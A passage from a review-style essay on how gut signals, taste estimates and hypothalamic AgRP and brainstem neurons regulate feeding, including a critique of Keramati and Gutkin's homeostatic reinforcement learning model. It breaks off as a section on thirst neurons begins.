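More recent work supports a fast vagal signal. Buchanan, Rupprecht and colleagues (2022), in *The preference for sugar over sweetener depends on a gut sensor cell*, point to neuropod cells, which sit in the gut wall and connect directly to vagal fibres. Switching these cells off with light, or blocking their chemical signal to the nerve, stopped mice from showing a learned preference for sucrose over sucralose. Yamada, Natsubori and colleagues (2025), in *Immediate glucose signaling transmitted via the vagus nerve in gut–brain neural communication*, traced the effect of intestinal glucose through SGLT1, the vagus and dopamine to the frontal cortex. *Gut–brain circuits for fat preference* reports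 that the preference for fat also relies on signals from gut to brain.

### Fooling the gut sensor

Taste provides an estimate of what food will do for the body, and signals from the gut correct it. But the gut, like the tongue, measures the body's energy gain only indirectly. SGLT1, a glucose transporter in the gut, responds to certain molecules that usually accompany energy, because starch and table sugar both release glucose. Researchers have used other sugars to separate SGLT1's response from the energy the body gains.

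| Sugar | Gives the body energy | Activates the glucose-sensing vagal neurons | Mice learn to prefer it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glucose | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| MDG | No | Yes | Yes |
| Fructose | Yes | Hardly | No |
| Galactose | Yes | Yes | No, in a test with stomach infusions |

Mice learn to prefer MDG, a sugar that gives them no energy, but fail to detect the energy in fructose. Sclafani reports the same pattern in hungry mice that received the sugars through a stomach tube, so it does not depend on the sugars' taste.

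Tan and colleagues found that galactose activates the same vagal neurons as glucose, but Sclafani and Ackroff had reported in 2012 that stomach infusions of galactose gave mice no preference for the paired flavour. Activity in these neurons may not be enough to create a preference when a sugar has other, less pleasant effects, or the dose may have been wrong.

Tan and colleagues also produced the signal without sugar. They gave mice a choice between cherry and grape drinks, one sweetened twice as strongly as the other. They had altered the relevant brainstem neurons so that the drug clozapine would activate them, and they added clozapine to the less sweet drink. The share the mice drank from that bottle rose from 18% to 61%. In unaltered mice it rose only from 19% to 21%, so the drug's taste and ordinary effects can't explain the change.

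Artificial sweeteners activate sweet taste receptors on the tongue but not this gut sensor, which may be why they have done little to reduce people's appetite for sugar. Tan and colleagues suggest developing sweeteners that activate both. The after-effect would then no longer distinguish the sweetener from sugar, and an animal or person consuming it could correct the mistake only through slower signals about energy.

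### When fullness counts against a flavour

After-effects can also make a flavour less attractive. In a 1994 experiment, hungry rats tended to prefer a flavour they had sham fed with concentrated Polycose to one they had drunk with Polycose and digested. If a flavour's value grew only with the energy that followed it, the rats should have strongly preferred the digested one.

One explanation is that sham-feeding rats drink more and so spend longer enjoying the taste. But the taste of Polycose does not seem to add much value to a flavour paired with it. In another experiment, rats sham fed large amounts of flavoured 16% Polycose without coming to prefer its flavour to a comparison flavour. More probably, the flavour paired with digested Polycose lost some value, because concentrated starch fills the gut and ends the meal while the rat still wants to drink.

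The 1994 result was only a tendency, and other rats have preferred a flavour paired with stomach infusions of 16% Polycose to one paired with 8%. More energy can therefore raise a flavour's value, at least at moderate concentrations. Rats seem to learn from both after-effects that signal useful food and after-effects that signal they have had enough. The second kind may also contribute to the learned stopping signal that fades during repeated sham feeding. A preference test measures only their combined effect, so a rat that shows a weak preference may still have detected the energy.

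### Sweetness that stops predicting energy

If animals learn what a taste means from its after-effects, a diet full of calorie-free sweeteners might make sweetness a worse guide to energy. Swithers and Davidson tested this in *A Role for Sweet Taste* (2008) on male rats that ate yogurt alongside unlimited chow. One group received plain yogurt on three days a week and yogurt with glucose on three others, so the sweet yogurt had about twice the calories. A second group had saccharin in place of glucose, so sweetness didn't predict extra calories. Because the glucose group got more energy from its yogurt, a third group ate only the glucose yogurt, on three days a week, to match the 104 kcal the saccharin group got from yogurt.

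After five weeks the saccharin rats had gained more weight and carried more fat than the other two groups. They had not eaten significantly more, averaging 3,986 kcal in total, compared with 3,837 and 3,809 for the other groups. In a second experiment lasting two weeks, the saccharin rats did eat significantly more than the glucose rats. Swithers and Davidson then gave both groups a small portion of a sweet chocolate drink they had never tasted. The glucose rats made up for some of the drink's calories by eating less chow afterwards, but the saccharin rats did not eat less.

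The result with the new drink matters most, because it suggests that the rats had learned something about sweetness in general. Tan and colleagues' mice could simply learn which bottle was better, without relying any less on sweetness as a sign of calories. But the yogurt groups were small, with 8 to 11 rats each after Swithers and Davidson excluded those that ate less than 70% of the yogurt. The saccharin yogurt also contained calories, so the rats had reason to learn that sweetness added no calories, but not that sweet food had none.

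The same laboratory later found greater weight gain with acesulfame K and stevia too, and larger effects in male rats on energy-rich diets. But in 2016 Robert Boakes and colleagues independently ran two experiments modelled on the yogurt study, and their rats gained more weight on glucose yogurt than on saccharin yogurt. Swithers and Davidson's effect on weight is therefore not reliable enough to treat as a general consequence of sweeteners, even in rats.

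In people, the evidence on how sweeteners affect weight is mixed. A 2022 World Health Organization review found that people who used sweeteners in randomised trials ended up slightly lighter than those who did not, mainly when the sweeteners replaced sugar. Long-term observational studies linked sweeteners with higher weight, but this may be because people who are gaining weight switch to diet drinks. The trials are better evidence about what happens when someone gives up sugar. They provide little evidence on whether sweetness becomes a weaker signal of calories, since a person could get worse at eating less after sweet food and still lose weight by consuming fewer calories overall.

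A recent review, *Do Nonnutritive Sweeteners Alter Appetite and Food Preferences in Children?*, accepts the rodent evidence that sweetness and calories provide separate rewards, but finds that this evidence does not show how children choose food. A trial of Swithers and Davidson's idea in people would have to vary how well sweetness predicts calories while keeping total calories equal, then measure how much less people eat after an unfamiliar sweet snack.

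## A taste-based estimate inside the homeostatic learning model

An animal that has learned what follows a flavour can use the flavour to judge food before the after-effects arrive. Keramati and Gutkin build this into homeostatic reward by giving every outcome two separate effects. The actual effect $K$ moves the internal state. The estimated effect $\hat K$, which the animal judges from taste and other sensed properties, sets the reward:

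$$r_t = D(H_t) - D(H_t + \hat K_t), \qquad H_{t+1} = H_t + K_t$$

An animal can compute this reward as soon as food touches its tongue. This fits the finding that dopamine neurons respond to unexpected food immediately, before the food is digested. It also explains why food infused into a vein is not rewarding, since food without a taste has an estimated effect of zero. The estimate could come from evolution or from earlier learning.

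Keramati and Gutkin's condition for stability, that this estimate is unbiased, means that it has to be right on average.

### Water by mouth and by tube

The model's main test case is an experiment that David McFarland published in 1969. Thirsty birds learned to peck a green key for water to drink. McFarland then disconnected the green key and introduced a yellow one. For one group, the yellow key delivered water to the mouth, and for the other, it sent the same amount through a tube into the stomach. Both groups gradually stopped pecking the green key. The birds that drank pecked the yellow key more and more, then less, while the birds with the tube never took up pecking it.

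Keramati and Gutkin's simulated agents learn how much water to expect from each key and value a peck by how much that water would reduce their thirst. In the agents that drink, pecking rises as they learn what the yellow key delivers. It later falls because each drink reduces their thirst less as they approach the setpoint. Ordinary reinforcement learning models explain only the rise, and older models of homeostasis explain only the fall. The agents with the tube sense no water, so they stop pecking while still thirsty.

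An estimate of exactly zero for anything that bypasses the mouth is too low, at least for food, because rats learn from nutrients in the stomach. But it is a passable approximation. According to *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, even the rats that pressed a bar for food pumped into the stomach earned only about 30% of their normal calories that way.

McFarland also varied how much of the water went to the mouth and how much to the stomach, and the birds stopped after the same total amount whatever the split. The model reproduces this because the internal state changes by the actual amount of water. An agent that gets half of each delivery by mouth and half by tube comes to expect 0.5 units per peck but receives 1. It pecks more slowly than an agent that drinks the whole unit, but it stops at the same total. Keramati and Gutkin predict that real animals will likewise become sated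 faster when more of the water goes through the mouth.

This agent's estimate is badly biased, but the agent still reaches its setpoint because it can read its true state and keeps pecking until the deficit is gone. The bias would do more harm if the agent could choose between options. For example, it would prefer 0.6 units delivered entirely by mouth to one unit delivered half by mouth and half by tube.

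### Sham feeding pays the same reward forever

A biased estimate does much more damage when the food has no actual effect. Suppose an animal's energy is 10 units below the setpoint, its drive is the square of the deficit, and each mouthful tastes like 1 unit. In real feeding, the first mouthful gives a reward of $10^2 - 9^2 = 19$, the second gives 17, and so on down to 1 for the tenth. These rewards add up to 100, the initial drive. An eleventh mouthful would take the animal past its setpoint and give a reward of −1, so it stops.

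In sham feeding, the first mouthful also brings a reward of 19. But the food drains out and the deficit stays at 10, so every later mouthful brings 19 too. After a hundred mouthfuls, the animal has collected a reward of 1,900 and is as hungry as before. If it has burned a unit of energy in the meantime, each mouthful now brings 21.

Discounting stopped the agent from gaining reward from pointless loops when the estimate was right, but it doesn't prevent sham feeding here. With γ = 0.9, the ten real mouthfuls have a discounted value of about 76, while endless sham feeding has a discounted value of 190. An agent that planned ahead and could choose between them would sham feed until it starved.

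The algebra shows where the extra reward comes from. With an estimated effect, the sum of discounted rewards becomes

$$D_0 - (1-\gamma) \sum_{t \ge 1} \gamma^{t-1} D_t + \sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t \left[ D(H_t + K_t) - D(H_t + \hat K_t) \right]$$

The part before the last sum is the result for a correct estimate, which rewards the agent only for keeping its drive low. The bracket is the actual drive after an outcome minus the drive the estimate predicted. In the sham-feeding example, this difference is 100 − 81 = 19 per mouthful, so all of the reward comes from the estimate's error.

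An unbiased estimate does not quite make the bracket vanish on average, because the drive is a curved function of the deficit and errors in the two directions don't cancel. Suppose a mouthful provides 1 unit, but the animal estimates 0 half the time and 2 the other half. At a deficit of 10 it computes rewards of 0 and 36, which average 18, whereas a correct estimate would give 19. This effect is small compared with that of a food that tastes nourishing but isn't.

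### Letting after-effects correct the estimate

The obvious remedy is to let the animal learn from what happens after it swallows. Duriez, Bergerot and colleagues (2023), in *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding*, use the rule

$$\hat K \leftarrow \hat K + \epsilon\,(K - \hat K)$$

where the learning rate $\epsilon$ is the fraction of the error that the animal corrects each time. In sham feeding $K$ is zero. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the estimate would shrink by a tenth with every mouthful, and after 22 mouthfuls the reward would have dropped from 19 to about 2. A lower learning rate would spread this over several meals, but sham feeding should still fade.

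Duriez and colleagues applied their model to salt. A sodium-deficient rat eagerly drinks strong salt solutions that it would normally avoid. It drinks lithium chloride just as readily because lithium tastes like sodium to an inexperienced rat, although lithium doesn't correct the deficit. It mostly ignores potassium chloride. The researchers adjusted their simulated rats until potassium made up about a tenth of what they drank in a ten-minute test against sodium, as it does in real rats.

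When these agents had a choice between sodium and lithium, they drank the two about equally, again like real rats. This match is less impressive because Duriez and colleagues gave both salts a single shared estimate from the start. That estimate settled at about half the true effect of sodium, since only about half the drinks delivered sodium. In longer simulations, these agents took more drinks to reach the setpoint than agents that had sodium and potassium, and they drank more in total. When only lithium was available, the estimate fell almost to zero within 25 simulated minutes, and the agents became as unlikely to drink lithium as potassium.

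A cleaner test of this last prediction would let sodium-deprived rats with open stomach tubes drink ordinary salt water. Giving them lithium alone would confound the result, because lithium makes rats ill and they would soon avoid it for that reason.

The model also matches dopamine measurements reasonably well. In sodium-deprived rats, squirts of sodium or lithium solution into the mouth raised dopamine in the nucleus accumbens, while potassium did not. The response to sodium was smaller in the last five of ten squirts than in the first five. The model's reward prediction errors show both patterns. But each comparison used only five or six rats, and a response that weakened just from repetition would look much the same as one that weakened because the deficit was shrinking.

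Sham feeding is a harder test for the relearning rule, which predicts it poorly. Rats sham feed more with practice, and monkeys continued for as long as a year. Only Hull's dog behaved as the rule predicts. Real meals of the same food could have kept the monkeys' estimate high, but that can't explain why intake rose in Davis and Smith's rats when they had no real meals between tests.

Duriez and colleagues, however, cite work on mice in which a taste raised dopamine only if the animals had learned that it came with nutrition. One of Keramati and Gutkin's reviewers also pointed them to Beeler and colleagues' 2012 paper, *Taste uncoupled from nutrition fails to sustain the reinforcing properties of food*. So animals probably do revise the value of a taste, but more slowly than a rule that corrects the estimate at every mouthful would suggest.

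The rule also has a timing problem. In the simulations, the agent compares $\hat K$ with $K$ within the same 15-second trial as the drink. A body that could measure the actual effect that quickly would not need an estimate. In a realistic version, the agent would have to work out, perhaps half an hour later, which of several foods caused a change in the blood.

### Overeating and the peer review

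eLife at first rejected Keramati and Gutkin's paper, then reconsidered it after an appeal. One of its editors had objected that people and animals do many things that plainly don't serve homeostasis, such as becoming obese and taking drugs. In the published peer review, Keramati and Gutkin reply that they had already simulated irrational behaviour of this kind. They also added a section on overeating, which uses the palatability bonus $T$.

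The model needs a bonus to produce overeating because overestimating the energy in very sweet food makes an agent that reads its true state stop eating too early. Suppose a mouthful worth 1 unit tastes like 4. At a deficit of 2, the agent calculates that another mouthful would leave it 2 units above the setpoint, which is no improvement, so it stops eating while still hungry. The inflated estimate can make the agent choose the wrong food, but it can't make it eat past its setpoint.

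The bonus can. With squared drive, a mouthful at deficit $d$ earns

$$2Kd - K^2 + T = 2K\left(d + \frac{T}{2K}\right) - K^2$$

which is what the same mouthful would earn without the bonus if the deficit were larger by $T/2K$. A bonus of 4 on food worth 1 unit per mouthful makes the agent eat as if it were 2 units hungrier. In the simulations, agents that could choose between ordinary food and equally nutritious but more palatable food preferred the palatable food and settled above the setpoint.

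The formula implies that the same bonus causes more overeating when food is less nourishing. If each mouthful provided half a unit, the agent would eat as if it were 4 units hungrier. If the food had no energy, the agent would keep eating whatever its internal state. The model can therefore accommodate overeating, but this is weak evidence about why people overeat, because Keramati and Gutkin chose the bonus to produce that behavior.

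Another reviewer called the distance from a setpoint a "convenient fiction" that corresponds to no biological property, and doubted that anyone could falsify a theory with so many adjustable parameters. Keramati and Gutkin responded with five predictions. They also said they had fitted the parameters to McFarland's two-key experiment, then used the same values to simulate his experiment on when birds stop. That test is fairly easy to pass because agents whose state moves by the actual amount of water will stop at about the same total under almost any parameters.

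Another objection was that the proof linking reward to stability holds only inside the theory, because the theory defines reward as a fall in drive. Keramati and Gutkin accepted this and added "Within this framework" to their abstract. The proof is still useful because it shows what must be true for such an agent to regulate itself well, including that the agent knows its own state.

### An estimated state as well as an estimated effect

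Keramati and Gutkin model agents that always know their true internal state, and conclude from this that satiation depends only on what food and water do after swallowing, not on taste. McFarland's birds fit that conclusion, but much other evidence does not. Thirsty men and monkeys slow their drinking before their blood changes, and the brain's hunger and thirst neurons become less active before the body has absorbed much. Correcting the true state doesn't reliably stop eating either. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* describes dogs that received their daily calories through a vein and did not eat less.

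The underlying problem is that a taste-based estimate delivers the reward on time, but the internal state still changes late. In the simulations, the state $H$ changes as soon as the agent swallows, but suppose each mouthful took effect only after the animal had taken 20 more. An animal 10 units below its setpoint would earn a reward of 19 for each of the first 21 mouthfuls, as in sham feeding. It would stop only when the first ten had taken effect, after eating 30 mouthfuls, three times what it needed.

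Uchida, Hikida and Yamashita (2022), in *Computational Mechanisms of Osmoregulation*, modelled an experiment by Lee and colleagues on sodium-deprived mice. Putting salt water into the stomach before a test did not reduce how much salt the mice then drank, but a strong salty taste in the mouth during the test did. This is hard to explain if satiation depends only on the body's true state.

Their model reproduces both results while still giving the agent its true state. For the stomach infusion, they started the agents halfway to the setpoint, and these agents still found salt rewarding enough to drink about as much as the others. For the salty taste, they let the agents taste salt on every trial whether or not they drank. Doing nothing then earned a reward too, so the agents drank less, even though the taste did nothing to relieve their need. A mouse whose appetite for salt had actually subsided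 would also drink less in this test, so the match doesn't show which explanation is right. Uchida and colleagues acknowledge that their model cannot represent the different speeds of signals from taste, the gut and the blood.

Duriez and colleagues also recognise that signals from the stomach and throat can stop a rat from drinking before it has restored its sodium. They propose spreading real tests over several short sessions so that a full stomach doesn't confuse the results. This is a reasonable way to study sodium balance, but it doesn't explain why the rat stops early.

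To explain this, the model needs an estimated state as well as an estimated effect. The simplest version would keep a running count of food swallowed but not yet absorbed. Each mouthful would add $\hat K$ to the count, absorption would move food from the count into the sensed state, and the animal would compute its drive from the two together. Signals from the stomach and intestine would correct the count if the food was no longer there. Keramati and Gutkin come close to this when they suggest that future models could give the agent a noisy view of its internal state. They also note that their palatability bonus is equivalent to underestimating that state by $T/2K$.

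With such a count, an animal 10 units below its setpoint would earn rewards of 19, 17, 15 and so on for successive mouthfuls, whether or not the food drained away, and it would stop after ten. Rats do roughly this the first time they sham feed. When no signal from the gut confirmed the meal, the count would fall and the animal would become hungry again, like the rats that resumed eating after Young and colleagues drained their stomachs.

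The count may also help explain why rats sham feed more with practice. Suppose that repeated sham feeding halves the estimate to 0.5 units. The reward for the first mouthful is then only 9.75, but the animal needs 20 mouthfuls before the count is high enough to stop the meal. A falling estimate therefore makes each mouthful less rewarding and the meal longer, at least until the reward no longer outweighs the effort of eating. This would reconcile relearning with Davis and Smith's results, but it predicts that practised rats should start their sham meals less eagerly than new ones. If they start just as eagerly, the brain must keep two estimates for the same taste, one for how rewarding the food is and one for how filling it is.

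The model needs a further assumption to explain the monkeys' behavior, because their normal meals of the same food should have kept their estimate accurate. The gut would have to correct the count of mouthfuls within minutes, before that count could end the meal. A small amount of food in the intestine did stop the monkeys from eating, which is consistent with a count that needs early confirmation from the gut. But it is equally consistent with an intestinal signal that stops eating by itself, without any count.

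## Hunger neurons that fall silent before food is absorbed

If the brain keeps a running estimate of food that is on its way but not yet absorbed, the activity of AgRP neurons is a likely place to look for it. This small population of cells sits in the arcuate nucleus of the hypothalamus, at the base of the brain, and becomes more active as an animal goes without food. Switching the neurons on makes a sated mouse eat voraciously, and adult mice that lose them can stop eating altogether.

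In 2015, three groups recorded these neurons in awake mice and found that their activity drops within seconds when a hungry mouse notices food. For years, most researchers had thought that the neurons only tracked hormones and nutrients in the blood, which would make their activity fall slowly as the body absorbed a meal.

### Recording from a moving mouse

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2015), in *Sensory detection of food rapidly modulates arcuate feeding circuits*, used fibre photometry to measure the activity of AgRP neurons in mice. They injected a virus that made the neurons produce a protein that glows more brightly when a cell is active. An optical fibre above the cells measured their combined glow while the mouse moved around. In slices of brain tissue, the glow rose in proportion to the number of nerve impulses. In living mice, an injection of ghrelin, a stomach hormone that increases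 hunger, raised the glow by 71% within five minutes.

Photometry gives one reading for the whole population, so it could miss a few cells that do the opposite of the rest. Betley, Xu and colleagues (2015) followed individual cells with a miniature microscope fixed to the mouse's head (*Neurons for hunger and thirst transmit a negative-valence teaching signal*). Mandelblat-Cerf and colleagues (2015) used electrodes, which record nerve impulses directly (*Arcuate hypothalamic AgRP and putative POMC neurons show opposite changes in spiking*).

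### The drop before the first bite

When Chen and colleagues gave a pellet of chow to mice that had fasted overnight, about 63% of the drop in AgRP activity happened within 20 seconds. On average, 96% of the drop had happened by the time a mouse took its first bite, which they estimated from video.

The size of the drop depended on how hungry the mouse was, how much it liked the food and whether it could get at it:

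| What the mouse encountered | State of the mouse | Change in AgRP signal |
|---|---|---|
| Rubber stopper | Fasted | +5% |
| Chow | Fasted | −37% after 5 minutes |
| Chow | Well fed | −5% after 5 minutes |
| Peanut butter | Fasted | −54% after 5 minutes |
| Peanut butter | Well fed | −24% after 5 minutes |
| Peanut butter it could see and smell but not reach | Fasted | −39% after 2 minutes |
| Peanut butter hidden under the cage, which it could only smell | Fasted | −12% after 1 minute, gone by 8 minutes |

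Peanut butter lowered the neurons' activity even in a mouse that already had chow, but adding chow after peanut butter had no further effect. This suggests that the activity reflects the best food available, not just the arrival of food.

Betley and colleagues found that activity fell in 106 of 110 neurons when a hungry mouse received chow, and rose in only one. A wooden block also lowered activity, but the activity recovered soon after the mouse touched the block. The rubber stopper did not lower activity in Chen and colleagues' mice, perhaps because those mice had encountered the stopper in their home cages and learned that it was not food.

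The drop depends partly on learning. It occurred the first time Chen and colleagues' mice encountered chocolate, so it doesn't require experience with the particular food. But it became faster with practice, and its time constant fell from 40 seconds in the first trial to 17 in the fourth. Betley and colleagues played a brief sound with a flash of light before giving mice liquid food. At first this cue slightly raised AgRP activity. After repeated pairings, it lowered activity before the feeding spout appeared, and the food itself had little further effect.

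According to the review *Lateral hypothalamus and eating* (2025), cells in the lateral hypothalamus relay learned cues to the AgRP neurons through the dorsomedial hypothalamus. These cells respond more strongly to cues for foods with more calories.

Cues that don't involve the sight or smell of food can also lower AgRP activity. In *AgRP Neuron Activity Predicts and Tracks the Glycemic Response to Oral Glucose* (2026), mice received glucose through a tube into the stomach. In mice that had been through this before, AgRP activity began to fall before the glucose arrived, presumably because they had learned to associate the procedure with it.

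When Chen and colleagues took the chow away again, the neurons' activity recovered slowly. When the mice had food for two minutes, the time constant was 15 seconds for the drop and 258 seconds for the recovery. The mice had little time to digest anything, so the slow recovery probably comes from how the brain processes the cue.

### Calories keep the neurons quiet

Food cues alone cannot keep AgRP activity down for long. Beutler, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamics of gut-brain communication underlying hunger*, put chocolate in a cage where fasted mice could see and smell it but not eat it. Activity was 20% below baseline after five minutes but only 7% below after twenty, with the chocolate still there. When the mice could eat the chocolate, activity fell by 29% and was still 25% below baseline at twenty minutes. It stayed low after the experimenters removed the remaining chocolate.

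Eating involves taste and swallowing as well as calories, so the researchers next infused food directly into the stomach. Ensure, a liquid meal, lowered AgRP activity from baseline by 15% within five minutes, 20% by the end of the infusion, and 25% ten minutes later. Infusing water had no effect, so stretching the stomach is not enough to lower activity. Each mouse responded the first time it received Ensure, so this response, unlike much of the response to cues, does not have to be learned.

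Sugar, fat and protein each lowered activity when infused alone, and stronger solutions lowered it more. Sucralose had no effect. Beutler and colleagues concluded that the response depends on the number of calories, not their source.

The gut signal through which mice learn to prefer sugar is a less accurate measure of calories than the signal that quiets AgRP neurons. Fructose and galactose quieted these neurons about as well as glucose did, but mice did not learn to prefer either sugar. The AgRP neurons must therefore receive information that the preference circuit does not. Infusing MDG, the modified glucose that supplies no energy, would be a stronger test of Beutler and colleagues' conclusion that the neurons respond to calories. If they do, MDG should leave them active.

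Betley's laboratory reached a similar conclusion in experiments led by Zhenwei Su and Amber Alhadeff. Calorie-free gels lowered the activity of AgRP neurons only briefly, whereas nutrients caused a lasting drop. After a single experience of a food's calories, the neurons responded more strongly to its sensory cues. In Neuroscience News' *Shutting Off Hunger’s Alarm System*, Betley calls the neurons a "sensitive alarm system" and nutrients its main regulators.

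This second phase prevents a cue from replacing a meal. If a cue could quiet the neurons permanently, a hungry mouse could relieve its hunger just by looking at food. A sham-fed mouse would probably show the early drop in activity and then a rebound, which would fit the finding that rats resumed eating after experimenters drained their stomachs.

But the gut signal also begins before the body has absorbed much of the food, and it does not simply follow blood glucose. Fat and protein lowered AgRP activity without changing blood glucose. Glucose injected into the abdomen kept blood glucose high for at least half an hour, but AgRP activity had almost returned to normal by then. Beutler and colleagues found that several gut hormones can carry the signal, while leptin, the hormone that reflects body fat, takes hours to act.

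*Obesity causes selective and long-lasting desensitization of AgRP neurons to dietary fat* (2020) reports that AgRP neurons in obese mice respond less to fat in the stomach.

### Taste and gut signals in the brainstem

Like AgRP neurons, cells in the caudal nucleus of the solitary tract receive an early signal from the mouth and a later one from the gut. This brainstem region helps to end meals. In *Sequential appetite suppression by oral and visceral feedback to the brainstem*, Ly, Oh and colleagues (2023) recorded two types of cell there that reduce eating.

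The first type, PRLH neurons, showed sustained activity when food went straight into the stomach. When mice ate normally, the same neurons fired in short bursts that coincided with eating and depended on taste. Manipulating their activity changed how long each bout of eating lasted, on a scale of seconds. The second type, GCG neurons, responded to stretching of the gut. Their activity followed the total amount eaten, and activating them reduced eating for tens of minutes.

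Taste slows the pace of eating, while signals from the gut limit the size of the meal. This may help explain why sham feeding does not turn into continuous gulping. A sham-fed animal's PRLH neurons should still restrain each burst of eating, but its GCG neurons would get little of the stretch signal they need to end the meal.

*Cellular coding of ingestion in the caudal brainstem* (Ly, Yi and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from the same laboratory, extends this to the nucleus as a whole. When food went directly into the stomach, most cells became steadily more active over many minutes, in line with the total amount delivered. When mice ate the same food, this gradual increase disappeared, and most cells responded within seconds to food touching the mouth. These fast responses didn't need the usual pathways from the gut.

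This is a reason to be cautious about stomach infusions in general. They show what gut signals can do alone, but the brain may respond differently to the same signals when the animal has also tasted the food. Infusions could therefore exaggerate how much the gut contributes to quieting AgRP neurons during an ordinary meal. This problem applies less to the chocolate experiment because the mice ate normally, although that experiment can't separate the effects of calories and taste.

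### What the early drop might mean

Beutler and colleagues interpret the early drop as a forecast of the coming meal. They propose that AgRP activity combines a slow signal about stored energy, a signal about calories eaten in the last few minutes and a prediction of what the animal is about to eat. The activity would then be an estimate of the animal's remaining need. This explains why the drop is larger for peanut butter than for chow, is smaller in a mouse that is already full, and reverses if the food disappears.

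Mice with a larger drop in AgRP activity ate more over the next 20 minutes, and the size of the drop accounted for about 36% of the variation in intake. However, many of these mice had received stomach infusions of nutrients, which could have reduced both the drop and the appetite even if neither predicted the other. AgRP activity was also already low after the infusions, so it had less room to fall.

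Another experiment partly resolves this second worry. Beutler and colleagues injected fasted mice with a bacterial toxin that makes them feel ill but does not itself change AgRP activity. The drop in AgRP activity in response to food shrank from 35% to 13%, and average intake fell from 0.57 to 0.10 grams. The mice that ate nothing showed almost no drop. This rules out low starting activity as the whole explanation, but it doesn't prove that the neurons predict intake, since illness might make food less interesting in every way.

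Chen and colleagues proposed that the drop in AgRP activity ends foraging. AgRP neurons make mice search and work for food as well as eat it, and a mouse that has found food no longer needs to search. In a separate test, they gave mice a liquid meal from a spout. AgRP activity declined slightly before each bout of licking and levelled off at the first lick, as expected if it drives mice to approach food more than to eat it. If the proposal is right, food that a mouse cannot reach should quiet the neurons only briefly, because the mouse still needs to find something it can eat.

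The foraging account explains the effect of calories less well. Putting Ensure in the stomach lowered AgRP activity by 21% even in well-fed mice, which had little reason to look for food. The account also doesn't obviously explain why the drop varies with the size of the coming meal. Perhaps a mouse that has found only a little food should keep searching, but then the foraging signal would have to include a prediction of meal size.

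*A hypothalamic circuit for anticipating future changes in energy balance*, a 2025 preprint, describes recordings that continued for days. After the experimenters took away the food, AgRP activity rose faster than one would expect if it depended only on dwindling energy stores. Part of the signal seems to come from cells in the paraventricular hypothalamus, a neighbouring region that is not thought to sense leptin. The rapid rise fits both accounts, because a mouse whose food is gone can expect to eat less and also has a reason to start searching.

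Training mice on two cues that predict the same meal could separate the accounts. After one cue, the meal would be available immediately. After the other, the mouse would have to search for a long time to find it. If the neurons' activity reflects expected intake, both cues should lower it by a similar amount. If the neurons drive foraging, their activity should stay high after the second cue until the search is over.

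Betley and colleagues argue that AgRP activity is unpleasant, as people report hunger to be, and that a fall in activity teaches an animal to prefer whatever came with it. Mice came to avoid places where the experimenters had artificially activated these neurons, although they did not learn to press a lever to turn the neurons off. On this view, the quick recovery of AgRP activity after touching a wooden block teaches the mouse that the block was not worth approaching.

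This account is compatible with either of the others. A signal that predicts a meal could also act as a teaching signal, and it would arrive early enough to reinforce the approach to food. The drop in activity may also be part of a broader loss of appetite that begins before eating. *A food-sensitive olfactory circuit drives anticipatory satiety* (2025) describes a circuit in mice through which the smell of food promotes satiety before a meal.

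### Why mice keep eating

Mice begin to eat just as their AgRP neurons become quiet, which is odd if these neurons drive hunger. The timing is even harder to explain under homeostatic reward, where reward is the drop in drive. Suppose a mouse is 10 units below its setpoint, its drive is the square of the deficit, and it sees a pellet worth 10 units. If AgRP activity represented the drive and fell in advance by the pellet's full effect, the drive would drop from 100 to 0 at the sight of the pellet. The mouse would receive the entire reward before the first bite, and eating would add nothing.

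Chen and colleagues suggest that the mouse eats because it has learned that if it leaves the pellet, the drive returns to 100 and the mouse loses the reward it had gained. This explanation works in principle, but it requires the mouse to keep eating to prevent a hunger it no longer feels.

The best-supported answer is that the effects of AgRP activity outlast the activity. In one of Beutler and colleagues' experiments, well-fed mice normally ate 0.21 grams of food in an hour. They ate 0.74 grams after an hour of artificial AgRP stimulation that ended before the food arrived, and 1.24 grams when the stimulation took place while food was available. So earlier activity is enough to produce a large meal, but the natural drop in activity probably limits how much the mice eat.

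*Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement signal* (2016) found that the same kind of advance stimulation made mice prefer the food they ate afterwards. This suggests that the effect that lasts after stimulation makes food more attractive, whereas the unpleasant effect that Betley and colleagues studied occurs while the neurons are active.

*Sustained NPY signaling enables AgRP neurons to drive feeding* (2019) identified neuropeptide Y (NPY) as a likely messenger. AgRP neurons release three main signalling chemicals, and the researchers removed each in turn. Mice without NPY in these neurons no longer ate more after advance stimulation, while mice lacking either of the others still did. Putting NPY back restored the effect.

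The lasting signal may work partly through dopamine. In *Need-selective gating of dopamine neuron cue responses by real and virtual hunger*, a 2025 preprint, activating AgRP neurons in sated mice strengthened the response of dopamine neurons to food cues. *A hypothalamic circuit links hunger to mesolimbic dopamine to drive feeding* (2026) found that AgRP activation increased dopamine release when food appeared. The effect was modest for an unfamiliar food and grew once the mice had experience with it.

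This would explain why food is more rewarding to a hungry animal, but both experiments artificially activated the AgRP neurons when food would normally quiet them. The dopamine account therefore still depends on a signal that outlasts the natural drop in their activity.

A simpler possibility is that the neurons never become completely quiet. Mandelblat-Cerf and colleagues found that their firing dropped when food became available but stayed above the level in sated mice. The remaining activity might be enough to sustain eating. This seems plausible for chow but less so for peanut butter, which almost abolished detectable bursts of activity in the AgRP fibres running to the paraventricular hypothalamus, a pathway known to drive eating.

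A hidden subgroup of hunger neurons that becomes active during meals is less likely. Chen and colleagues raised this possibility, but activity rose in only one neuron in 110 in Betley and colleagues' recordings.

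## Thirst neurons quenched before water is absorbed

Hunger neurons become quiet at the sight of food, and this drop in activity could reflect either an expected meal or the end of a search. Thirst neurons are easier to interpret because their activity falls as a thirsty mouse drinks, holds steady when the mouse pauses, and climbs again after about a minute if the drink was strong salt water.

### Where the brain senses thirst

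Thirst should track both the concentration and the volume of the blood. The neurons near the third ventricle that sense concentration lie mainly in two small structures, the subfornical organ and the organum vasculosum. Both connect to the median preoptic nucleus, which lies between them.

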